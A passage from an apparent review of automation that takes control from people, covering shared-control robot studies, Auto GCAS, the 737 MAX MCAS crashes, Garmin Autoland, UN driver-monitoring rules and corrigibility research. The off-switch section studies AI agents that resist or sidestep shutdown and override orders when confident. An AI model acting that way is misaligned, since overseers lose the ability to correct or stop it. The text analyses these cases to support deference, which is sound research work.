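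The number of switches fits these accounts. Operators made about 11.7 switches themselves when the software could also switch, 2.6 more than when only they could. The software made 3.4 switches, slightly more than that increase, which is what we would expect if operators reversed most of its interventions. People also took longer in trials where the software intervened more (correlation 0.68). The interventions may have slowed them down, or the software may have intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

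The operators had changed their immediate goal, but the software still measured progress towards the old one, so it could not distinguish stopping to read a sign from neglecting the robot. After each switch the software waited a couple of seconds before it could switch again, but this did not prevent the conflict because the operators' detours lasted longer. An operator who immediately reverses a takeover probably had a reason for going slowly, but the software considered only speed and error. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator intends, explaining each switch, and letting either side refuse one.

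### Strong and weak assistance

A robot can also add its own commands to the user's instead of taking turns. In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, described this with a single formula:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The user has full control when α is 0, and the robot does when α is 1. For example, the user might steer the arm to the right at 10 centimetres per second while the robot steers it to the left at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres per second. With α at 0.6, it moves left at 2 centimetres per second, and the user has lost control of the direction without any visible handover.

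The robot set α according to its confidence, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the object it expected the user to grasp and D is a fixed distance. In the timid mode, the robot assisted more as its confidence rose, up to a limit short of full control. In the aggressive mode, it took control as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

Eight students used both the aggressive and timid modes to grasp the farther of two objects. The researchers varied whether the grasp was easy or hard, and whether the robot aimed for the right object or for whichever was nearer, which was at first the wrong one. When the robot was right and the grasp was hard, every participant was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the robot was wrong, they clearly preferred timid help. When the robot was right and the grasp was easy, opinions were split. Some chose the timid mode, even though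 it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

The aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer overall, but the researchers had made the robot wrong in half of the tasks. A robot that was right 95% of the time could reverse that result, so comparing the modes on each kind of task is more useful than comparing their averages.

This measure of confidence also has a weakness that makes an aggressive takeover riskier. It depends on how close the arm is to an object, not on whether the user wants that object. If D is one metre and the arm is 40 centimetres from the wrong object, confidence is 0.6. If the robot then pulls the arm 20 centimetres closer, confidence rises to 0.8, even though the user resisted throughout. Participants said they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing it go wrong, and that they could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

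Two earlier studies by other researchers seemed to disagree, one favouring aggressive help and the other manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concludes that the amount of help should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on the person. *SARI* (2022) cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared control to either a fully autonomous robot or one they had to guide entirely themselves.

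A robot might know a better way to do the task than the user does. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot to guide people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while keeping their trust. Steering someone away from a method they chose on purpose is an override even if the robot's method is better, which makes it different from a mistaken guess about which object they want.

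### Letting a robot allocate the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied authority over a whole team's work. Each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit, then build it. The robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, longer than most people.

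Every participant tried three ways of allocating the work, in varying order: assigning all the tasks themselves, choosing only their own tasks and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot assign everything. The robot always decided the order of the tasks. It used a scheduling program called Tercio, which tried 25 allocations and kept the best schedule.

Participants took about five minutes to assign everyone's tasks and about two to choose only their own, while the robot needed 30 seconds. Participants preferred to let the robot decide everything, although the researchers had expected them to prefer choosing only their own tasks. The more authority participants had over the allocation, the less they wanted to work with the robot again. Greater human authority also made the team less efficient.

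People gave up the choice of who did what, including which tasks they did themselves. In return they had a faster team and no planning to do, and the experiment does not show which of these they valued more. Each trial lasted about 15 minutes, and five minutes of assigning 16 small jobs with pen and paper would have been a noticeable chore. Participants had to judge the team's speed by impression because the researchers did not tell them how long the planning and building had taken. An experiment in which people could edit the robot's schedule would help separate a dislike of planning from a willingness to give up control.

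A second experiment replaced the robot with a person who appeared to write the schedule by hand, although Tercio still produced it. People valued human teammates more than robotic ones overall, but giving a teammate authority to allocate tasks raised their opinion of the robot more than of the person. They were also more likely to give themselves an unusually large share of the work when their teammate was a robot.

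Gombolay and colleagues point out that workers can draw identity and security from their roles, and that taking control away from them might alienate them and eventually reduce productivity. Their participants had no such role to lose, because they were volunteers recruited around a university campus, with an average age of 27. The robot allocated tasks before work began, so nobody had to give up a half-finished task. The results are good evidence that people will accept a computer's schedule for a short job, but they provide little evidence of how factory workers would respond to a robot that took over their work.

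### Allocation by stress and past speed

Some systems change a person's workload while the work is under way. In *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (2020), Mina, Kannan and colleagues proposed a rule for dividing a patrol area among robots, some operated by people and others running by themselves. Each robot's share is proportional to a score based on its condition, its recent performance and, if it has an operator, the operator's condition, which the system could estimate from signs of stress such as heart rate. The score is the average of these measures multiplied by the lowest of them.

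In an invented example, a robot's condition is 1.0 (perfect), its performance is 0.9 and its operator's condition is 0.9. Its score is 0.93 × 0.9 = 0.84. If two autonomous robots score 0.64 each, the human-operated robot gets 40% of the area. If the operator's condition falls to 0.5, the score drops to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the share to 24%, although the operator is performing as well as before. One stress detector that Mina and colleagues describe was right about 80% of the time, so an operator could lose work because of a false reading.

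The rule cuts the share to zero if an operator stops working, so it treats a deliberate pause like a breakdown. It makes the change gradually because a sudden change in workload can overwhelm people.

The most recent of these experiments tested ARFA, a method by which a robot assigns its own failures to people. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) compared ARFA with assigning failures at random. The 20 participants worked in pairs with a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves. One person in each pair worked remotely through a screen, and the other was in the room with an augmented-reality headset. Both solved small Sudoku puzzles until the robot asked one of them to deal with a simulated failure, such as a bad grip or a hidden box.

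| Measure | Random | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Time the robot spent waiting for failures to be resolved (s) | 313 | 258 |
| Time to finish the whole task (s) | 633 | 572 |
| Failures resolved in time by the pair | 69% | 85% |
| Failures resolved in time by the remote operator | 40.5% | 55% |
| Difference between the two people's time spent on failures (s) | 132 | 34 |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

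Random assignment is easy to beat here. The person in the room resolved almost every failure in time under both methods, so any rule that sent more failures to that person would have raised the pair's success rate. More interestingly, ARFA raised the rate while dividing the time more evenly and without slowing the puzzles. Comparing ARFA with a simple fixed rule, such as sending each type of failure to whoever had handled it better in training, would show how much the adaptive calculation adds.

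ARFA gives each failure to the person with the highest score:

score = capability × [urgency × (1 + speed) / (1 + urgency) − share of work]

Capability depends on how well the person's estimated abilities match the failure. Speed is 1 minus the fraction of a set time limit that the person takes, on average, to resolve a failure. Share of work is the person's portion of all the time spent on failures so far.

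Under this formula, the less capable person can be assigned a failure that is not urgent. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds, urgency is 0.1, and each person has done half of the work. Ana averages 20 seconds and has a capability of 1, while Ben averages 60 seconds and has a capability of 0.5. The part in brackets is −0.34 for Ana and −0.37 for Ben. Multiplying by capability leaves Ana at −0.34 but raises Ben to −0.19, so Ben gets the failure. Subtracting the share of work after multiplying by capability would avoid this.

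The formula could also reward delay. An operator who takes longer gets a lower speed and a larger share of the work, which both make further requests less likely. Someone who wanted to work on a puzzle undisturbed could therefore respond slowly, much as a user of Electric Elves could have avoided giving a talk by ignoring the question. The participants may not have known the rule and had little reason to exploit it in a short experiment, but hospital staff would have months to notice the pattern.

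Genua and colleagues do not include a step for taking a failure back from a person who is slow to resolve it. The robot waits, and a late result affects only later assignments. This avoids conflict over control but leaves the robot idle if the person never responds.

### Authority and loss of skill

The researchers in these experiments set the goal, so they could treat a faster finish as a better one. This works well for comparing speed, and reasonably well for comparing workload and first impressions. But a person with authority over a task can also change its goal or postpone it. To test how a system handles that authority, researchers could give some participants a good reason to go slowly, withhold that reason from the software, and count how often the software overrides the delay.

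Measuring loss of skill would take much longer than a 15-minute trial, because a person who rarely does a job may get worse at it over months. This loss could matter a great deal in the arrangement Sellner and colleagues tested, in which robots call an operator when they are in trouble. Their newcomers were still far behind the experts after 14 hours of practice, and an operator who handles only occasional failures might take a very long time to get that much practice. Researchers could measure the loss by having some operators work with automatic takeover and others without it for several months, then switching the automation off and comparing how well both groups do the job by hand.

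## Aircraft and cars that take control from a person, 2014 to 2026

Some aircraft and cars take control from the person operating them, without asking, when their software detects danger or gets no response. These machines can kill people by acting wrongly or by failing to act, whereas a robot's mistake in a 15-minute laboratory trial usually wastes a few seconds. The designers of these aircraft and cars had to decide in advance what evidence justifies a takeover, how long to wait, how much control to take, and how the person gets it back.

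### A pull-up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to it. In 2014 the Air Force began flying F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up by itself.

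The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. In a recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up hard. The software compares the predicted path with a stored map of ground heights, plus a safety margin. The pilot keeps control until the path is about to stop clearing the ground by that margin, and then the system starts the recovery.

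In a simplified example, an aircraft dives towards flat ground at 200 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. It first rolls level, which takes one second and 100 metres of height, and then pulls up along a circular arc. If the net pull is four times gravity, the radius is 200² / (4 × 9.8), or about 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) = 137 metres before it stops descending. With a margin of 50 metres, the recovery has to begin at a height of 287 metres, about 2.9 seconds before impact. A pilot who pulls up equally hard at 400 metres never notices the system. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the recovery has to begin at about 733 metres, 4.2 seconds before impact, so no single height or warning time would suit both dives.

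The equation that Scerri and colleagues used for office assistants supports the same timing. In this case, waiting does no harm until the last moment when recovery is possible, and enormous harm after it. If there is any chance that the pilot will respond, the system should wait until just before that moment.

Waiting also gives better evidence that the pilot is in trouble, because almost every alert pilot who is diving on purpose will have pulled up by then. Most of those who haven't need help, and the software does not have to determine why. According to Defence Blog, the system protects a distracted or overloaded pilot in the same way as an unconscious one. The pilot can override it, on the F-16 by pressing a switch on the control stick, and gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

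Three rules guided the design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that because avoiding collisions comes last, the system does nothing unless it is clear that the danger is real and that acting would help. The rules are in this order because needless pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, or lead them to switch the system off and lose its protection. Fighter pilots often have to fly low, so a more cautious system would interrupt them constantly.

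AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but does not date the count. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one of the earlier saves. Because the system acts so late, most of these pilots would probably have crashed without it. The same count would be much less convincing for a system that stepped in 30 seconds earlier, when many pilots would still have recovered by themselves. AFRL does not give a count of needless pull-ups.

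### MCAS and the pilots' corrections

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

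The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed too high an angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, although it had interrupted automatic nose-down stabiliser movements on earlier 737s.

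A pilot could respond to every MCAS activation and still lose control of the aircraft. If MCAS turned the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after six rounds. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly corrected it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

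The Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS for the rest of the flight with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done this and reached their destination. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the earlier crew did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches. The pilots on the next flight had to work out what was happening while their control column shook to warn of a stall and their instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights.

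The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted stabiliser movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, but it had not tested this with those alarms active.

An override that works early in an emergency may not work a minute later. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew did use the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

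The conflict for control between MCAS and pilots was a far more dangerous form of the one Chiou and colleagues saw between software and robot operators. MCAS needed a limit on how often it could restart after a pilot had reversed its action.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign in November 2020 that added that limit. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. It also compares the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Pilots must train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

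With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it leaves control to the pilots, as Auto GCAS does in uncertain cases. If each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults were independent, both would do so on only one flight in 10 billion. Ice or a shared maintenance mistake could affect both sensors at once, so the real improvement would be smaller.

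### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland takes over much more than either of these systems. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. About 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real World Emergency Landing After In Flight*.

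Autoland's first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine Beechcraft with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that Autoland engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell past the safe limit. The pilots chose to leave it on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched the system, ready to take back control, and it landed safely near Denver.

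Some reports blurred the difference between starting the system and leaving it on. AVweb's headline, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, credits the crew with the activation, but the operator's statement describes a decision not to switch the system off. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), gives no cause for the activation. Garmin confirmed the activation but did not immediately give details, so the account of what triggered it comes from the operator.

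Low cabin pressure was a good reason for Autoland to act without asking the pilots. Lack of oxygen can confuse pilots before they notice anything is wrong, and a confused pilot may insist on staying in control. But low pressure did not show that these pilots were incapacitated. They had masks and could still fly, yet Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" to the tower. One of the pilots made a few calls on the emergency frequency, apparently through a mask, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

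Clearing the airport was probably right anyway, since the crew had a real emergency. But the incorrect message could matter in another situation, for example if it led a controller to stop trying to reach a pilot who had important information.

Buffalo River Aviation also called the system "all-or-nothing" and gave this as one reason the pilots left it on. They might have preferred to let the software fly while they handled the radio. Their decision shows that Autoland was the better of their two options, but not that a full takeover was necessary. The landing is strong evidence that the system can bring an aircraft down in bad conditions, but it did not test whether the software can recognise an incapacitated pilot.

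### A driver who does not respond

A car with driver assistance may steer and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. If the driver stops paying attention, the car cannot wait, because it is still moving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, requires these systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, give increasingly strong warnings, and then stop the car safely.

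The original text, in force since September 2024, sets the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 kilometres per hour. The times below are counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. Times in brackets apply if the system can confirm that the driver is still watching the road.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s) |
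| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Instruction to take back control immediately | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Start of the response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

A manufacturer can skip steps or act sooner. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 167 metres in the 5 seconds before the first eyes-on request and 600 metres in the full 18 seconds. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council argues that even the first 5 seconds is too long, and wanted a limit of 2 seconds, or 3.5 at most. The paper cites a study in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

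An earlier warning does little harm, because a driver who is paying attention can respond by looking up. Stopping earlier is riskier, because a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. It would be reasonable to shorten the time before the first warning by more than the time before the stop. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement*, a draft protocol from Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, distinguishes a microsleep, which lasts up to several seconds, from unresponsiveness caused by sudden illness or extreme fatigue. A warning may wake a driver from a microsleep but not rouse an unresponsive one, so each unanswered warning strengthens the case for stopping.

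According to Mütze, the older rules allowed up to 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning, and up to 30 before an alarm. After another 30 seconds, the system switched itself off, giving control of a moving car to someone who had shown no sign of being able to take it.

The stopping manoeuvre comes from a separate UN steering rule, Regulation 79. If the car can change lanes by itself or after the driver confirms, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway before stopping. States were unsure about this function when they added it in 2021. In the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), Germany asked about lane changes and pedestrian safety, while the carmakers' association said it knew of no crash or critical situation that such systems had caused. The vote was 7 to 0, with 27 abstentions.

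Inspectors also need to know exactly when a takeover begins so they can check whether the driver had enough time to prevent it. In September 2026 a UN working party agreed that a takeover starts when the car sends the signal that turns on its hazard lights. The car would have to wait at least five seconds after the warning before sending this signal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The final vote is due in March 2027.

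Drivers can override the assistance at any time. Turning the wheel to do so must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift five kilograms. If the driver brakes harder than the system, automatic speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it. MCAS, by contrast, restarted by itself after each pilot correction. Regulation 171 also requires the assistance to switch off for the rest of the drive if prolonged inattention has triggered the stopping response more than once.

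Under Regulation 171, if a car proposes a lane change that needs confirmation and the driver does not respond, the car must stay in its lane. If the driver does not respond to repeated warnings, the car must stop, because continuing in the same lane is usually safe only when someone is watching the road. Electric Elves used its five-minute timeout whether or not doing nothing would have been better.

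Giving control back also takes time. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports that the UK transport department doubted whether ten seconds was enough for a driver to take over from an automated lane-keeping system. Even putting the lid on a pen could delay or worsen a driver's response. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after a request to take over, so they could have their hands on the wheel without knowing what was around them.

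### The systems compared

The table compares the original MCAS with the other three systems. The Autoland column describes the flight of December 2025.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Autoland | Car with an unresponsive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger evidence | Predicted recovery path compared with a map of the ground | One sensor for the angle of the airflow | Low cabin pressure | Eyes or hands still off after warnings |
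| Time left for the human | Until the last moment when an automatic recovery can work | No warning before the first movement, then five seconds after each correction | No delay reported before it engaged, but at least 19 minutes to switch it off | Up to 18 seconds with eyes off the road, or 30 with hands off the wheel |
| Scope and duration | One manoeuvre lasting seconds | Nose-down movements of up to nine seconds, repeated without limit | The rest of the flight, including radio messages and engine shutdown | Slowing to a stop, sometimes after changing lanes |
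| Ease of override | A switch on the control stick | A thumb switch stopped it briefly, and two cutoff switches stopped it for good | Pilots could switch it off, but could not keep only part of it | Steering, braking or switching the system off |
| Return of control | As soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground | After each movement, until the next one | After landing, unless the pilots took over | When the driver responds, or after the stop |

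MCAS took a small action compared with an automatic landing, but it was the most dangerous of the four. It acted on weak evidence, pilots had almost no time to respond, and their override did not last. Autoland took over nearly everything, but two alert pilots had many minutes to watch it and could have switched it off. Even a small takeover can therefore be dangerous if a person cannot understand what is happening and stop it in time.

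A strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, within limits. Auto GCAS leaves a pilot no time to approve the pull-up, which is acceptable because the evidence is strong and the manoeuvre ends within seconds. A system with equally little time and weaker evidence would need a much easier override. An unconscious person can't use an override, so the evidence has to be strong enough and the action safe enough without one.

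### From a narrow takeover to a broad one

The success of Auto GCAS depends on unusual conditions. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, the software can calculate when a crash is about to become unavoidable, and the same short manoeuvre works in most cases. An agent that takes over a colleague's report or a manager's payment has no comparable way to calculate when to act. It may not know what the person is trying to achieve, and there may be no point after which waiting becomes disastrous.

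The same detector can also be much less reliable in a wider role. Suppose software recognises 98% of real emergencies and wrongly reports an emergency in 1% of other cases. If half of the situations it judges are real emergencies, 99% of its takeovers are justified. If it judges every delay, and only one in 1,000 is an emergency, that share falls to 9%. Auto GCAS avoids most of this problem by waiting until nearly all healthy pilots would have acted, but an agent that steps in at the first sign of slowness would have to judge many harmless delays.

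Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It could act only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load condition. The new version acted more strongly on less evidence, so reasoning that had been adequate for the first version no longer applied.

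Amendments to Regulation 171 have also relaxed the rules for assisted driving, so some cars can now begin manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation and omit the request to hold the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the main safeguard is now a check that the driver is looking ahead, which cannot detect whether the driver is paying attention. The regulation's introduction acknowledges the same limit.

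When delegates discussed the second set of amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last. Norway's representative warned that the wider rules might bring assistance too close to full automation. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation. The UN committee adopted the amendments that June.

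## Deference and the off switch, 2015 to 2026

A pilot can override Auto GCAS with a switch, and the software cannot prevent it. A more capable agent might be able to disable its switch, and might calculate that the person reaching for the switch is making a mistake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues addressed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), calling an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to resist, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

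Soares and colleagues set four requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to stop someone from pressing the button, or to press it itself. Any agents it creates should also obey the button. Soares and colleagues tried to meet these requirements by adjusting the agent's goals. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

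### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason why an agent would do better by keeping its switch. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, which has a value of U to the person, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
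- It can propose the action and wait. The person, who knows U, then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is greater, and on average this cannot be less than either of the other options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because it takes a press as evidence that the action would have been harmful.

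In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 7 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The published game has no penalty for waiting. If we add one, like the penalty for delay in Electric Elves, deferring remains better than acting as long as the total penalty is less than 6. At 0.5 per minute, the robot should ask if it expects to wait less than 12 minutes for an answer.

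### People who make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any pattern of human error. Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. The value of deferring is then:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

| Error rate | Value of deferring | Greatest delay cost worth accepting |
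|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 46% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | None |

The person can therefore be wrong almost half the time before the robot does better by acting alone, partly because the robot is so unsure whether the action is good. If it is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to a faultless person is worth 9.5. An error rate of just under 10% is then enough to remove the advantage of deferring.

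Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The same reasoning is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. Suppose the robot is 95% confident when it should be 70% confident, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 1 and deferring 5.7.

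### Obedience and missing features

A robot that learns from a person's orders can sometimes serve the person better by disobeying one. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at each step, estimates what the person values from all the orders so far, and does whatever looks best by that estimate. They defined its obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with following every order.

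If the robot's model of the person is right, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the person sometimes gives a poor order. As it learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that are best. Its advantage is eventually greatest with people who make many mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from them.

The results change if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant assumes a manager chooses suppliers only by price and speed. The manager picks a slower, more expensive supplier because it has a better safety record. No weighting of price against speed can explain that choice, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and orders from another supplier.

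In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeys. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

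They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same choice. With a complete list of features, the answer should almost always be yes. If it is often no, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

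The simulated people chose among ten actions, and their mistakes followed a simple formula, so the effects may not be the same size in real people. But an agent judging a slow colleague is very likely to miss some features. Chiou and colleagues' software, for example, did not account for an operator's wish to read a sign.

### A robot with the wrong goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that these results assume the robot is programmed correctly, although people most need an off switch when it has been programmed incorrectly. The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a type of model in which a robot learns what a person wants by observing what the person does.

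In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The person is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences. The risky action is worth 2 under the first set and −50 under the second. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates +54 instead of −50. The robot then rates the risky action higher under both sets of preferences, so no order can change its choice.

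The error and the second set of preferences coincide 5% of the time, which reduces the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good whatever the person tells it. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot values staying on at 54 and shutting down at 0.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- If designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. This yields 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the point where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it.
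- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but correctly programmed robots then shut down as well.
- Designers can compensate the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the robot's entire model of human values. This is a strong objection, since the robot in the off-switch game obeys because it expects to benefit from the person's judgement, and a serious error in its goals can remove that expectation.

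Even a correctly programmed robot may ignore a shutdown order if the game has more than one round. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it could still do good with the other one. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action next. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying.

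### A rule instead of a calculation

If a robot's reasons for deferring can fail, its designers can make deference a rule that takes priority over its other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact beyond the task, and doing the task. Their ranking is strict, so success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. The work includes a proof that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays bounded even if the agent has learned each objective imperfectly. A large error in the deference objective itself could still be dangerous.

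Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. A model that thinks its overseer is wrong may object, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or refuse to take part. It may not deceive the overseer, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants these prohibitions to hold even when the model is confident in its own judgement, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken values it is unaware of. The company accepts that they will sometimes prevent a model from doing something good.

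These principles treat refusing a task very differently from taking one over. If a manager decides to hold back a payment, a model that disagrees can tell her so, and can decline to help with the delay if it thinks the delay is seriously wrong, but it cannot send the payment itself.

### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person makes no mistakes and both want the same thing.

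In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
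|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

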